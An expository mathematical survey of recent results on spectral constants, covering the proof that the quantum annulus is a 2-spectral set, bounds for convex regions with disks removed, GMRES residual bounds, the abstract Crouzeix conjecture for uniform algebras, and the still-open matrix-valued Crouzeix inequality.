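K = max(ρ, 1 + √(ρ/2)).

λ must be negative where P has a negative eigenvalue, which raises ρ, but it can be positive where all of P's eigenvalues are positive, which lowers ρ. For ρ = 2 both expressions in the maximum equal 2, and for larger ρ the constant is ρ. For a particular matrix, one can compute the smallest eigenvalue of P(σ) along the boundary and use it as λ(σ).

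The proof is the perturbation lemma for 2-dilations with ρ in place of 2, a version that Lorist and Schwenninger had already stated in a remark. Take f with |f| ≤ 1 on Ω and let T = f(A). Let Q again be multiplication by f on the boundary, but define the isometry V by Vx = N(σ)^½x/√ρ. The errors are now

Eₙ = ρV*Q*ⁿV − T*ⁿ = gₙ(A) − (∫ f̄ⁿλ ds)I.

The only new term is a multiple of the identity. It commutes with T, and it is bounded uniformly in n because λ is bounded, so the errors still meet both conditions of the lemma. With c = ‖T‖ > 1 and the same x, u and m₁ as before, the telescoping sum gives

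c·m₁ ≥ −ρ²‖u‖²/(4(c − 1)²),

and expanding ‖u‖² gives

‖u‖² ≤ (2/ρ)·(c²(ρ − c) − c·m₁).

Together they imply

‖u‖²·(1 − ρ/(2(c − 1)²)) ≤ (2c²/ρ)·(ρ − c).

If c were larger than both ρ and 1 + √(ρ/2), the left side would be nonnegative and the right side negative. So c is at most the larger of those two numbers.

This also explains why the constants for regions with holes fall by more than the constant for W(A) did. Crouzeix and Greenbaum's 2019 paper used the formula K = c₂ + √(c₂² + c₁), where c₁ bounds the correction function g on Ω and 2c₂ bounds the boundary average of f against P. For a convex region, c₁ and c₂ are both 1. When the region has a hole, c₁ can be as large as 3, because from a point on the hole's edge the outer boundary takes up an angle of 2π and the edge itself another π. The old argument also had to estimate the integral of fλ separately from that of fN, so the correction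 counted twice. In the new proof, the size of g does not matter, and the integral of fλ is part of an error that only has to be bounded.

Greenbaum used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro in many parts of this work, according to the paper's disclosure statement.

### The annulus in full

Let R > 1, and suppose that ‖A‖ < R and ‖A⁻¹‖ < R. Then A multiplies the length of every nonzero vector by a factor between 1/R and R, and its eigenvalues lie in the annulus 1/R < |z| < R. Operator theorists call the class of such operators the quantum annulus. Von Neumann's inequality, applied to A and A⁻¹, shows that the disk |z| ≤ R and the outer region |z| ≥ 1/R are both spectral sets with constant 1. Their intersection, the annulus, requires a larger constant.

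On the outer circle, write σ = Re^(iθ). The outward normal is e^(iθ), and multiplying out shows that

2πP(σ) − (1/R)I = (1/R)(σI − A)⁻¹(R²I − AA*)((σI − A)⁻¹)*.

The middle factor is positive because ‖A‖ < R, so one can take λ = 1/(2πR). On the inner circle, of radius r = 1/R, the outward normal of the annulus points towards 0. This reverses the signs:

2πP(σ) + (1/r)I = (1/r)(σI − A)⁻¹(AA* − r²I)((σI − A)⁻¹)*.

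Here the middle factor is positive because ‖A⁻¹‖ < 1/r, and λ = −1/(2πr). The circles have lengths 2πR and 2πr, so λ integrates to 1 on the outer circle and −1 on the inner one. The total mass is

ρ = 2 − 1 + 1 = 2,

and the annulus is a 2-spectral set for A. When ‖A‖ or ‖A⁻¹‖ equals R, one can apply the result to slightly larger annuli and take the limit.

The two corrections even cancel for each function f separately, because the integral of fλ is the mean of f on the outer circle minus its mean on the inner circle, and both means equal the constant term of the Laurent series of f. The original lemma with factor 2 is therefore enough for the annulus, and Lorist and Schwenninger list this case as an immediate consequence of their work.

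No constant smaller than 2 works for any R. The matrix A = (0 1/R; R 0), which has norm R and is its own inverse, gives a first lower bound. For f(z) = z + 1/z, the norm of f(A) = 2A is 2R, while the largest value of |f| on the annulus is R + 1/R. For R = 2 the ratio is 1.6. Tsikalas (2021), in *A note on a spectral constant associated with an annulus*, brought the ratio arbitrarily close to 2 with a shift operator that moves each basis vector to the next place. The operator multiplies lengths by R for n steps, then divides them by R for n steps, and repeats this pattern. Each run of multiplications starts at a "valley" and ends at a "peak". From a valley, n steps forwards or backwards lead to a peak and multiply the length by Rⁿ. For a vector with equal weights on many valleys, each peak between them receives two equal contributions, so zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ produces a norm close to 2Rⁿ, while its largest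 absolute value on the annulus is Rⁿ + R⁻ⁿ. For R = 2 the ratio is 1.88 with n = 2 and 1.97 with n = 3, and it tends to 2 as n grows.

### Fifty years of bounds for the annulus

Allen Shields gave the first bound in 1974, 2 + √((R² + 1)/(R² − 1)), which grows without limit as R approaches 1. As *K-spectral sets and intersections of disks of the Riemann sphere* (2007) recounts, Shields asked what the best constant is and whether it stays bounded for thin annuli. Badea, Beckermann and Crouzeix showed that it does, with a bound that never exceeds 2 + 2/√3, about 3.15. The 2019 paper lowered this bound to 1 + √2 by showing that |g| ≤ 1 on an annulus, just as on a convex region.

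Earlier work had already suggested that the answer was 2. McCullough and Pascoe (2022), in *Geometric Dilations and Operator Annuli*, reported numerical evidence for this value. Jury and Tsikalas (2023), in *Positivity conditions on the annulus via the double-layer potential kernel*, proved it for 2×2 matrices with a single eigenvalue. Pascoe (2025), in *The spectral constant for the quantum cross and asymptotically sharp bounds*, proved the bound 2(1 + 2R²/(R⁴ − 1)), which tends to 2 as the annulus widens.

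Pascoe's limiting case is the set of pairs of matrices Z and W of norm at most 1 with ZW = WZ = 0, which he calls the quantum cross. If numbers z and w satisfy the same conditions, at least one of them is 0, so |z + w| ≤ 1. But if Z and W are both (0 1; 0 0), their sum is (0 2; 0 0), which has norm 2 and is the extremal matrix for Crouzeix's inequality.

*Spectral estimates in the quantum annulus and in the numerical annulus* (Crouzeix, 2025) gave the last improvement before the proof. Its bound, 1 + √(1 + 2/(R² + 1)), is smaller than 1 + √2 for every R.

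| Bound for the quantum annulus | R = 1.1 | R = 2 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields, 1974 | 5.24 | 3.29 | 3.01 |
| Crouzeix and Greenbaum, 2019 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Pascoe, 2025 | 12.43 | 3.07 | 2.04 |
| Crouzeix, December 2025 (matrices only) | 2.38 | 2.18 | 2.01 |
| Crouzeix and Greenbaum, 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For a wide annulus, the last step was tiny for matrices but larger for operators on an infinite-dimensional space, because Crouzeix did not know whether his 2025 bound holds for them. The usual way to extend a matrix bound to operators fails here because projecting an operator onto a finite-dimensional subspace keeps its norm below R but can make the norm of the inverse much larger, or leave no inverse. The 2026 theorem applies to operators directly.

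It does not cover several operators at once. In *Spectral constants for the quantum annulus*, Pal, Pascoe and Tomar (2026) studied pairs of commuting operators from this class and functions of two variables, each ranging over the annulus. They proved that the best constant is at least 4, and their upper bound tends to 9 as R grows.

The constant 2 does extend to other regions between two circles. If ‖A − ω₁I‖ ≤ R₁ and ‖(A − ω₂I)⁻¹‖ ≤ R₂, then the region inside the circle of radius R₁ around ω₁ and outside the circle of radius 1/R₂ around ω₂ is a 2-spectral set for A. If the second circle lies inside the first, a Möbius map (az + b)/(cz + d) turns the region into an annulus centred at 0. If the circles cross, such a map turns it into the intersection of a disk and a half-plane, which is convex, and the theorem for numerical ranges applies. The earlier constant was 1 + √2 in both cases.

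### Cutting disks out of a convex region

Now let Ω₁ be any convex region that contains W(A), and remove a disk of radius r around a point ξ. Suppose that r is at most 1/w((A − ξI)⁻¹), so that the disk contains no eigenvalues in its interior. Outside the hole, P is positive and λ = 0. On the hole's edge, taking ξ = 0 for simplicity, the same calculation as for the annulus gives

2πP(σ) + (2/r)I = (1/r)(σI − A)⁻¹A(2I − 2 Re(σA⁻¹))A*((σI − A)⁻¹)*.

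Since |σ| = r, the numerical radius of σA⁻¹ is at most 1, and the right side is positive. So λ = −1/(πr) on the edge. If a fraction t of the removed circle lies inside Ω₁, the edge has length 2πrt, and

K = ρ = 2 + 2t.

The new constant is at most 4, compared with 3 + 2√3 (about 6.46) in the 2019 paper. The new formula also accounts for the hole's position. For a disk with only a tenth of its circle inside Ω₁, the constant is 2.2.

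If r is also at most 1/‖(A − ξI)⁻¹‖, half the correction is enough, as on the inner circle of the annulus, and K = 2 + t. The norm of a matrix is between one and two times its numerical radius, so the largest hole allowed under this extra condition has at least half the radius of the largest hole allowed without it.

Each removed disk adds a correction pⱼ to the bound on K, where pⱼ is 1 if the disk satisfies the norm condition and 2 if it satisfies only the numerical radius condition. For m removed disks, K is therefore at most 2 + s, where s = Σpⱼ. The table compares the constants.

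| Region | Constant in 2019–2023 | Constant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annulus, with ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖ at most R | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 2 |
| Convex region without a disk, numerical radius condition | 3 + 2√3 ≈ 6.46 | 2 + 2t, at most 4 |
| Convex region without a disk, norm condition | 2 + √7 ≈ 4.65 | 2 + t, at most 3 |
| Annulus, with w(A) and w(A⁻¹) at most R | between 6 and 3 + √10 ≈ 6.16 | 4 |
| Convex region without m disks | 1 + s + √((1 + s)² + 2m + 1) | at most 2 + s |

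The fourth row concerns the numerical annulus, the class of operators with w(A) ≤ R and w(A⁻¹) ≤ R. The disk of radius R is convex and contains W(A), and the removed circle lies entirely inside the disk, so t = 1 and K = 4. The old figures in this row overstate the gain from the new proof, because Jury and Tsikalas had already obtained the constant 2 + √7 for this class in 2023, and Crouzeix proved 2 + √(4 + 2/(R² + 1)) for matrices in December 2025. Crouzeix's bound is 4.10 for R = 2.

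A 2×2 example shows that no constant below 4 works for every R. Let A = (0 1/a; a 0) with a > 1. This matrix is its own inverse, and its numerical range is an ellipse that reaches R = (a + 1/a)/2 on the real axis. For f(z) = z + 1/z, the norm of f(A) is 2a, while |f| is at most R + 1/R on the annulus. The ratio of the norm to this bound is 3.95 when a = 20 and tends to 4 as a grows. The limit 3 for the smaller hole cannot be lowered either. For the same matrix and f(z) = 2z + 1/z on the disk of radius R with the disk of radius 1/a removed, the corresponding ratio is 2.98 when a = 20 and tends to 3 as a grows.

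For a fixed R, the best constant for the numerical annulus may still be below 4. At R = 2, the 2×2 example gives a ratio of 2.99, and Jury and Tsikalas's bound for 2×2 matrices with a single eigenvalue, 2 + 2(R² − 1)/(R² + 1), is 3.2.

Cutouts are useful for matrices with hidden blocks, where W(A) fills the gap between groups of eigenvalues. Greenbaum and Wellen took an 8×8 matrix with two random 4×4 blocks, one of them shifted by 8, and cut W(A) in two by removing a disk centred at 3.5. Their constant for the two pieces was 6.46, not much better than the 8.01 from the Cauchy integral, but it is now at most 4. In their example with three blocks, they removed two disks under the norm condition, and the constant from the general formula drops from 6.74 to 4. They also computed a constant of 4.19 numerically, and the new theorem gives about 2.78 from the same data.

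### GMRES when 0 lies in W(A)

For GMRES, one removes the disk of radius 1/w(A⁻¹) around 0. The relative residual after k steps is then at most K · min_p max_{z∈Ω} |p(z)|, where K ≤ 4, Ω is the remaining region, and the minimum is over polynomials p of degree at most k with p(0) = 1.

This bound is useful only if the disk breaks through the boundary of W(A). If it lies entirely inside, the remaining region surrounds 0. By the maximum principle, a polynomial with p(0) = 1 then has absolute value at least 1 somewhere on the region, and the bound never falls below K. Crouzeix and Greenbaum therefore require that

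the distance from 0 to the boundary of W(A) is less than 1/w(A⁻¹).

The region then no longer surrounds 0. By Runge's theorem, some polynomial with p(0) = 1 has absolute value below 1 on the whole region, and taking higher powers of it gives bounds that tend to zero.

For the matrix A = (1 2g; 0 1), W(A) is the disk of radius g around 1. If g > 1, the disk contains 0, at a distance of g − 1 from the boundary. The inverse, (1 −2g; 0 1), has the same numerical range, so w(A⁻¹) = 1 + g. The condition g − 1 < 1/(1 + g) is equivalent to g² < 2, so the method helps for g between 1 and √2, where W(A) alone does not.

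How fast the bound falls depends on g. Two circular arcs bound the remaining region, so its exterior has an explicit conformal map. For g = 1.1, the constant is 2.99, and the best polynomials eventually shrink by a factor of about 0.865 per step. For g = 1.3, the constant is 3.39 and the factor is 0.958. As g approaches √2, the factor tends to 1. GMRES solves any 2×2 system in at most two steps, but the same constants and factors apply to matrices of any size with the same W(A) and w(A⁻¹).

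For Hermitian matrices with eigenvalues of both signs, the removed disk takes out the largest interval centered at zero that contains no eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues fill the intervals from −10 to −1 and from 1 to 10, then W(A) is the segment from −10 to 10, and w(A⁻¹) = 1. Removing the unit disk leaves the two intervals, on which the best polynomials shrink by a factor of 9/11 every two steps.

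The bound also reproduces the stagnation of GMRES for the n×n matrix that shifts the entries of a vector cyclically. The numerical range of this matrix is a regular polygon whose corners are the eigenvalues, which lie on the unit circle. Removing the open unit disk leaves only these corners. A polynomial p of degree below n with p(0) = 1 has mean value 1 over the corners, so |p| is at least 1 at one or more of them. The degree-n polynomial 1 − zⁿ is zero at every corner. The bound therefore gives no reduction before step n and a zero residual at step n, as happens for the worst starting vector.

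The 2019 paper describes an older method, which it credits to Choi and Greenbaum, that can handle some matrices for which the disk is too small. If B is an mth root of A, then p(A) = p(Bᵐ), so the theorem for numerical ranges can be applied to B. The constant is now 2, and the region consists of the mth powers of the points of W(B). As m grows, this region approaches the set of all e^z with z in W(log A), which never contains 0. For the matrix (1 2g; 0 1), the set does not surround 0 until g reaches π, so the method works for g well beyond √2. However, it requires the numerical range of a root or a logarithm of A, which is rarely available for a large matrix.

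The error bound for the rational Arnoldi method for f(A)b needs an extra condition, w(A_m⁻¹) ≤ w(A⁻¹), because it also uses the constant for the small projected matrix A_m. Without this condition, the region with the hole may not have the same constant for A_m. The condition fails for A = (1 0; 0 −1) and the starting vector b = (1, 1), because the first projected matrix is the number 0, which has no inverse. Crouzeix and Greenbaum checked that the condition held in the 2019 experiments with the pole at 0. GMRES does not need it, because its residual bound involves only polynomials of A itself.

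### Where the theorem gives a poor constant

On a disk of radius R around 0 with ‖A‖ ≤ R, the kernel is larger than it needs to be. The calculation for the outer circle of the annulus gives λ = 1/(2πR), so ρ = 1 and K = 1 + √½ ≈ 1.71, while von Neumann's inequality gives the constant 1. Here the integral of fN is exactly f(A), and since N is positive with total mass 1, ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 1. All the errors Eₙ are zero, but the general lemma does not use this because it must allow for any bounded errors that commute with T. A more direct argument may therefore give a better constant for ρ < 2.

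For strongly non-normal matrices, ρ becomes so large that the theorem does not improve on the Cauchy integral. For the 32×32 Grcar matrix and its 0.001-pseudospectrum, Greenbaum and Wellen's data give a constant of about 2,100 with the new theorem, practically the same as the 2,120 from the Cauchy integral.

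## The abstract form of the theorem for function algebras

The constant for the quantum annulus is 2, as it is for W(A), even though the annulus is not convex and an operator in the quantum annulus usually has a numerical range that covers the hole. The two proofs have the same form. In each, some average Φ(f) has norm at most 1, and 2Φ(f) is the sum of f(A) and the adjoint of another function of A. Since 2017, several operator theorists had hoped to prove Crouzeix's conjecture from facts of this kind alone, without using a region or a boundary integral. Lorist and Schwenninger describe this programme as turning "hard analysis" of functions into "soft analysis" of operators. The programme led to a more general conjecture, which was proved about five weeks after Jin's preprint.

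### From regions to algebras

The older bounds all start from the inequality ‖f(A) + g(A)*‖ ≤ 2 for |f| ≤ 1, where g is the correction function, but they use different methods to bound ‖f(A)‖. Ransford and Schwenninger (2017) compared the three methods in *Remarks on the Crouzeix–Palencia proof*. The Delyons inverted a map between functions on the boundary and got the constant (2π·diameter²/area)³ + 3, which is 515 for a disk and grows without limit as the region gets thinner. Crouzeix estimated g(A) directly in 2007. The argument of Crouzeix and Palencia needs only the inequality above and |g| ≤ 1, so Ransford and Schwenninger restated it as a lemma that doesn't involve the numerical range or the Cauchy transform.

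The general setting has three ingredients. The first is a uniform algebra F of continuous complex functions on a compact space X, such as a closed region of the plane. F contains the constants and is closed under sums, products and uniform limits, and ‖f‖ is the maximum of |f| on X. For example, F can consist of the functions that are continuous on a closed region and holomorphic inside it. If the region is the closed unit disk, F is the disk algebra.

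The second ingredient is a unital homomorphism θ. It assigns to each f in F an operator θ(f) on a Hilbert space, preserves sums, scalar multiples and products, and sends the constant 1 to I. Its norm ‖θ‖ is the supremum of ‖θ(f)‖ over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. If θ(f) = f(A), then ‖θ‖ ≤ K exactly when the region is a K-spectral set for A.

The third is an antilinear map α from F to itself. It respects sums, but α(cf) = c̄·α(f) for a complex number c. From θ and α one forms the average

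Φ(f) = ½(θ(f) + θ(α(f))*).

The adjoint cancels the conjugation in α, so Φ is linear. For a smooth convex region Ω around W(A), the abstract objects reduce to familiar ones.

| Abstract setting | Numerical range |
|---|---|
| F | functions continuous on the closure of Ω and holomorphic in Ω |
| θ(f) | f(A) |
| α(f) | the correction g, which is the Cauchy transform of f̄ |
| Φ(f) | half the integral of f against the double-layer kernel |
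| ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1 | follows because the kernel is positive |
| α(1) = 1 | Cauchy's formula for the constant function 1 |

In *An abstract approach to the Crouzeix conjecture* (2020; journal publication 2023), Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford conjectured that a homomorphism θ into the n×n matrices satisfies ‖θ‖ ≤ 2 if ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1, α(1) = 1, and ‖α(f)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ for every f.

The table shows why this implies Crouzeix's conjecture. Clouâtre and colleagues proved that the case of the disk algebra alone would be enough to imply the conjecture. If φ is a conformal map from Ω to the unit disk, one can take θ(f) = (f∘φ)(A) and carry the Cauchy transform over to the disk in the same way. The algebra is then the same for every matrix, and the shape of W(A) affects only θ and α.

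### Why α must fix the constants

Ransford and Schwenninger's short proof of their lemma, the fourth-power argument for 1 + √2, works in this setting almost word for word. It gives ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 + √2 whenever α is an antilinear contraction and ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1, with no condition on α(1). They also give an example showing that 1 + √2 is the best possible constant without such a condition.

Take A = (1 1; 0 0), with eigenvalues 1 and 0, and let the region consist of two small separate disks around these eigenvalues. Write a = f(1) and b = f(0). Since A² = A, f(A) is the matrix (a a−b; 0 b). Let α(f) be the constant −ā on the disk around 1 and −b̄ on the disk around 0. The diagonal entries cancel in the sum, and

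2Φ(f) = (a − b)·(0 1; −1 0).

Its norm is |a − b|, which is at most 2 if |f| ≤ 1, so ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1. But the function h with h(1) = 1 and h(0) = −1 gives h(A) = (1 2; 0 −1), which has norm 1 + √2.

This does not contradict Crouzeix's conjecture, because W(A) is convex and contains both eigenvalues, so it cannot lie in two separate disks. In the example, α(1) = −1, whereas the Cauchy transform always has α(1) = 1. Ransford and Schwenninger therefore asked whether requiring α(1) = 1 would lower the constant to 2.

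In the example itself, the condition has an even stronger effect. Only the values a and b matter, so we can regard f as a function on two points. Let θ(f) = (a (a−b)t; 0 b) with t ≥ 0, suppose that α(1) = 1 and ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1, and let c and d be the values of α(h) at 1 and 0. Then

2Φ(h) = (1 + c̄ 2t; (c̄ − d̄)t d̄ − 1).

The function h is real, and a map Φ with Φ(1) = I and ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1 sends real functions to Hermitian matrices, as the proof below explains. So c and d are real, and if t ≠ 0, then c − d = 2. The diagonal entries of 2Φ(h) are at most 2 in absolute value, so c ≤ 1 and d ≥ −1, and hence c = 1 and d = −1. Then Φ(h) = (1 t; t −1), whose norm is √(1 + t²). This exceeds 1 when t ≠ 0, which is impossible because ‖Φ(h)‖ ≤ 1. So t = 0, θ(f) is diagonal, and ‖θ‖ = 1.

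Clouâtre and colleagues proved that ‖θ‖ = 1 if F contains the complex conjugate of each of its functions. Norms between 1 and 2 can therefore occur only for algebras that lack some conjugates, such as algebras of holomorphic functions.

### The proof of the conjecture

Badea, O'Loughlin and Virtanen proved the conjecture on 1 September 2026 in *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*. They use Lorist and Schwenninger's perturbation lemma from the proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, but verify its hypotheses without a boundary kernel.

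They first show that Φ preserves nonnegative real parts. Suppose Re h ≥ 0 on X, and fix a vector x of length 1. The number x*Φ(h)x depends linearly on h, is at most ‖h‖ in absolute value, and equals 1 when h is the constant 1. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends this rule to all continuous functions on X without increasing its norm. A rule with these properties is the average against a probability measure on X. So x*Φ(h)x is the average of h, which has nonnegative real part. Since x was arbitrary, the operator Φ(h) also has nonnegative real part. Likewise, the average of a real function is real, which is why Φ(h) was Hermitian in the two-point example.

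This step needs Φ(1) = I, which follows from α(1) = 1. In the example with norm 1 + √2, Φ(1) is zero.

Now let ‖f‖ ≤ 1. For |w| < 1, the function (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) belongs to F and has nonnegative real part. Jin used the same functions. Applying Φ gives

H(w) = I + 2wΦ(f) + 2w²Φ(f²) + ⋯,

so H(0) = I and Re H(w) ≥ 0 for every w. A scalar function with these two properties is an average of the functions (ζ + w)/(ζ − w) over the circle |ζ| = 1, by a theorem of Herglotz. For H the same formula holds with positive operators as weights, and these weights add up to I. Naimark's dilation theorem turns the weights into corners of orthogonal projections on a larger space, and the projections define a unitary operator U there. If V is the isometry from the original space into the larger one, the formula becomes

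H(w) = I + 2w·V*U*V + 2w²·V*U*²V + ⋯.

Comparing the coefficients of wⁿ gives Φ(fⁿ) = V*U*ⁿV for every n ≥ 1.

Here V and U may depend on f, whereas in the concrete proof one V worked for every f. The proof still works because the perturbation lemma deals with one operator and its powers.

To apply the lemma, put T = θ(f)*. Then T*ⁿ = θ(fⁿ), and the errors are

Eₙ = 2V*U*ⁿV − T*ⁿ = 2Φ(fⁿ) − θ(fⁿ) = θ(α(fⁿ))*.

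Each Eₙ has norm at most ‖θ‖·‖α‖. They commute with T because T and all the Eₙ are adjoints of operators θ(h), which commute with one another. The lemma therefore gives ‖T‖ ≤ 2. This holds for every f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, so ‖θ‖ ≤ 2.

The theorem is stronger than the conjecture in two respects. α only has to be bounded, not contractive, and θ can take values in the bounded operators on any Hilbert space. The theorem therefore also answers Ransford and Schwenninger's 2017 question, which was about operators.

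Badea and colleagues also state a version without α. It requires a bounded linear map P such that P(1) = 2I, P preserves nonnegative real parts, and P(fⁿ) − θ(fⁿ) commutes with θ(f)* for every f and n.

### The cases proved earlier

The first positive result with holomorphic functions was for scalar corrections, where α(f) is always a constant. Then θ(α(f))* is a multiple β(f)I of the identity. Clouâtre and colleagues proved that adding such a term cannot lower the norm of θ once that norm exceeds 1:

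‖θ + βI‖ ≥ ‖θ‖ if ‖θ‖ > 1.

With ‖θ + βI‖ = 2‖Φ‖ ≤ 2, this gives the constant 2, even without the condition α(1) = 1. In the simplest case, some f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 attains the norm, so that T = θ(f) has norm c = ‖θ‖ and T*Tx = c²x for a vector x of length 1. For a small complex number w, the function (f − w)/(1 − w̄f) also has norm at most 1, so its image under θ has norm at most c. To first order in w, that image is T − wI + w̄T², and

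‖(T − wI + w̄T²)x‖² ≈ c² + 2(c² − 1)·Re(w̄·x*Tx).

If x*Tx were not zero, some choice of w would make this larger than c². So Tx is perpendicular to x, and (T + λI)x has squared length c² + |λ|², which is at least c².

Clouâtre and colleagues did not know whether their result for scalar-valued functions also holds for matrix-valued ones. *From Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford to Okubo-Ando* (Hartz and McCarthy, June 2026) proved that it does, for matrices of every size. The proof replaces the number w with a small matrix of numbers and uses the corresponding Möbius maps for matrices.

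The papers that proved Crouzeix's conjecture also proved two more cases of the abstract conjecture. In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin proved the semisimple case, where some basis makes all the matrices θ(f) diagonal at once. For a single matrix A, he could first approximate A by a matrix with distinct eigenvalues, but a general θ may not come from a single matrix, and then he could not use this approximation.

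The constant 2 is optimal even in the semisimple case. Jin's example multiplies the matrix (ε 2√(1−ε²); 0 −ε), which has eigenvalues ±ε, by factors slightly below 1. This matrix has an ellipse inside the unit disk as its numerical range. Its norm is 1 + √(1−ε²), which is about 1.995 for ε = 0.1 and tends to 2 as ε → 0.

Lorist and Schwenninger allowed every θ, including operator-valued ones, but assumed that Φ is completely positive, meaning that it preserves positivity even when applied entry by entry to matrices of functions. The double-layer average satisfies this condition because it extends to a positive map on all continuous functions on the boundary, and such maps are always completely positive. Under this assumption, standard extension and dilation theorems give one isometry V that works for all f. Badea and colleagues removed the assumption by constructing a separate dilation for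 each f.

The title of a paper by Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen mentions both the abstract conjecture and the matrix-valued Crouzeix conjecture in dimension three. *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* notes that their paper uses error identities related to those in the perturbation lemma. In their November overview, Putinar and Tsikalas credit Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen with the result in dimension three and cite a different paper for the proof of the abstract conjecture.

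### What one theorem now covers

To get the constant 2 for a new class of operators, one now has to find a suitable α and check that ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1. For 2-contractions this takes one line. An operator A belongs to the class C_ρ if there is a unitary operator U on a larger space such that Aᵏ is ρ times the corner of Uᵏ for every k ≥ 1. The class C₁ consists of the operators with norm at most 1. By a theorem of Berger, C₂ consists of those whose numerical range lies in the closed unit disk, the 2-contractions. For a polynomial f, the definition of C₂ gives

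f(A) + f(0)I = 2 × the corner of f(U).

If α(f) is the constant f̄(0), then Φ(f) is the corner of f(U), which has norm at most ‖f‖. The abstract theorem then gives ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2‖f‖, the bound that Okubo and Ando proved in 1975.

Their theorem also gives the bound ρ for every class C_ρ with ρ ≥ 1, because the correction is (ρ − 1)f(0)I and the perpendicular-vector argument applies. The matrix (0 ρ; 0 0) shows that the bound is sharp for ρ ≥ 2. For ρ < 2, it improves on the general version of the perturbation lemma, which gives 1.87 instead of 1.5 when ρ = 1.5. Hartz and McCarthy recovered the stronger, similarity form of the Okubo–Ando theorem from their matrix-valued result.

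For the annulus 1/R < |z| < R, the Cauchy transform of the conjugate sends zⁿ to R^(−2|n|)z^(−n), so α(1) = 1 and

2Φ(zⁿ) = Aⁿ + R^(−2|n|)(A*)^(−n).

The positive kernel N from the annulus calculation shows that ‖Φ‖ ≤ 1 if ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖ are less than R. The abstract theorem then gives the constant 2 for both matrices and operators. Jin's criterion applies only to matrices, so Jin also needed a dilation theorem of McCullough and Pascoe and a result of Exel and Loring on finite-dimensional representations to extend the result to operators.

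The version without α also covers a class of matrices that Jury and Tsikalas introduced, which contains the quantum annulus matrices with eigenvalues in the open annulus. Its condition is that the double-layer kernel P satisfies

R·P(σ) + P(τ)/R ≥ 0

for every σ on the outer circle and every τ on the inner one. The eigenvalues must also lie in the open annulus. For each vector x of length 1, there is then a number c with

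2πR·x*P(σ)x ≥ c ≥ −(2π/R)·x*P(τ)x.

We subtract c/(2πR) from x*P(σ)x on the outer circle and add cR/(2π) to x*P(τ)x on the inner one. Both weights are then nonnegative, and the integral of f against them is unchanged because f has the same mean on both circles. Integrating f against P therefore preserves nonnegative real parts, and the constant is again 2, as Jin had proved for this class. For the quantum annulus, c = 1 works for every x, so we can correct the kernel by a multiple of I. In the larger class, c may depend on x, but no common value is needed because in the abstract proof we check real parts one vector at a time.

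## Functions with matrix values, and similarity to a better-behaved operator

All the bounds so far are for number-valued functions, but some computations produce a whole array of functions of A at once. An example is the two-step Adams–Bashforth method for the equation y′ = Ay. With step size h, it computes

yₖ₊₂ = yₖ₊₁ + hA(1.5·yₖ₊₁ − 0.5·yₖ).

If one stacks yₖ₊₁ on top of yₖ in a single long vector, each step multiplies this vector by C(hA), where

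C(z) = (1+1.5z −0.5z; 1 0).

After n steps, the method has multiplied the starting vector by C(hA)ⁿ. Ideally, the 2×2 matrices C(z)ⁿ for numbers z in W(hA) would be enough to bound the size of this power.

In general, let F = [fᵢⱼ] be an m×m array of polynomials, or of functions holomorphic near W(A). Then F(z) is an m×m matrix for each number z, and F(A) is the block matrix that has fᵢⱼ(A) in row i and column j. The complete Crouzeix inequality is

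‖F(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖F(z)‖, with the maximum over all z in W(A),

and "complete" means that the constant 2 is the same for every m. For the time-stepping method it gives ‖C(hA)ⁿ‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖C(z)ⁿ‖ over W(hA).

The scalar theorem alone gives a bound that grows with m. If ‖F(z)‖ ≤ 1 on W(A), then every entry satisfies |fᵢⱼ| ≤ 1, so each block of F(A) has norm at most 2 and the whole matrix has norm at most 2m. For other sets, there may be no constant that works for every m. Putinar and Tsikalas recall a counterexample by Gilles Pisier, an operator for which the unit disk is a K-spectral set for some K but not a complete K′-spectral set for any K′. The numerical range does not have this problem, because the older constants 11.08 and 1 + √2 both hold for matrix-valued functions, but the improvement to 2 did not carry over to them.

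### Where the scalar proof stops

Most of the scalar proof works for F as well. The average Φ(F) is now the block matrix with entries ½∫fᵢⱼ(σ)P(σ) ds, and it has norm at most 1 when ‖F‖ ≤ 1 on the boundary. The double-layer identity becomes

2Φ(F) = F(A) + G(A)*, with G(z) = (1/2πi) ∮ F(σ)*/(σ − z) dσ.

The argument for the constant 1 + √2 also works for matrix-valued functions. With T = F(A), it uses the product T·G(A)·T, which equals (FGF)(A), and it never reorders the factors.

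The proof of the perturbation lemma moves Tⁿ in front of Eₙ in the product x*EₙTⁿx, where Eₙ is the error for Fⁿ. For matrix-valued functions, EₙT is GₙF applied to A and TEₙ is FGₙ applied to A. These can differ because the matrices F(z) and Gₙ(z) need not commute.

This already happens for a constant function. Let F(z) = (0 1; 0 0) for every z. Then the identity gives the constant G(z) = (0 0; 1 0), so FG = (1 0; 0 0) and GF = (0 0; 0 1). The inequality is trivial here because ‖F(A)‖ = 1, but the lemma does not apply.

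If Tⁿ stayed where it is, the next line of the proof would require the value of T*T at Tⁿx, but the choice of x only gives T*Tx = c²x.

Lorist and Schwenninger identified this obstruction in August and added that Jin's proof does not extend directly either. When the function has matrix values, each diagonal number in Jin's eigenvector basis becomes an m×m block, and the blocks don't commute. The abstract theorem for uniform algebras uses the same lemma. On 1 September 2026, Badea and colleagues wrote that the matrix-valued version of Crouzeix's conjecture "remains open".

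### Small matrices

Some special cases were proved much earlier. Badea, Crouzeix and Delyon proved the complete inequality for all 2×2 matrices A in 2006, with F of any size. Daeshik Choi's 2013 result covers weighted shift matrices, whose only nonzero entries lie just above the diagonal. Crouzeix and Greenbaum gave another proof for these matrices in *A New Proof that the Numerical Range is a Complete 2-Spectral Set* (2025).

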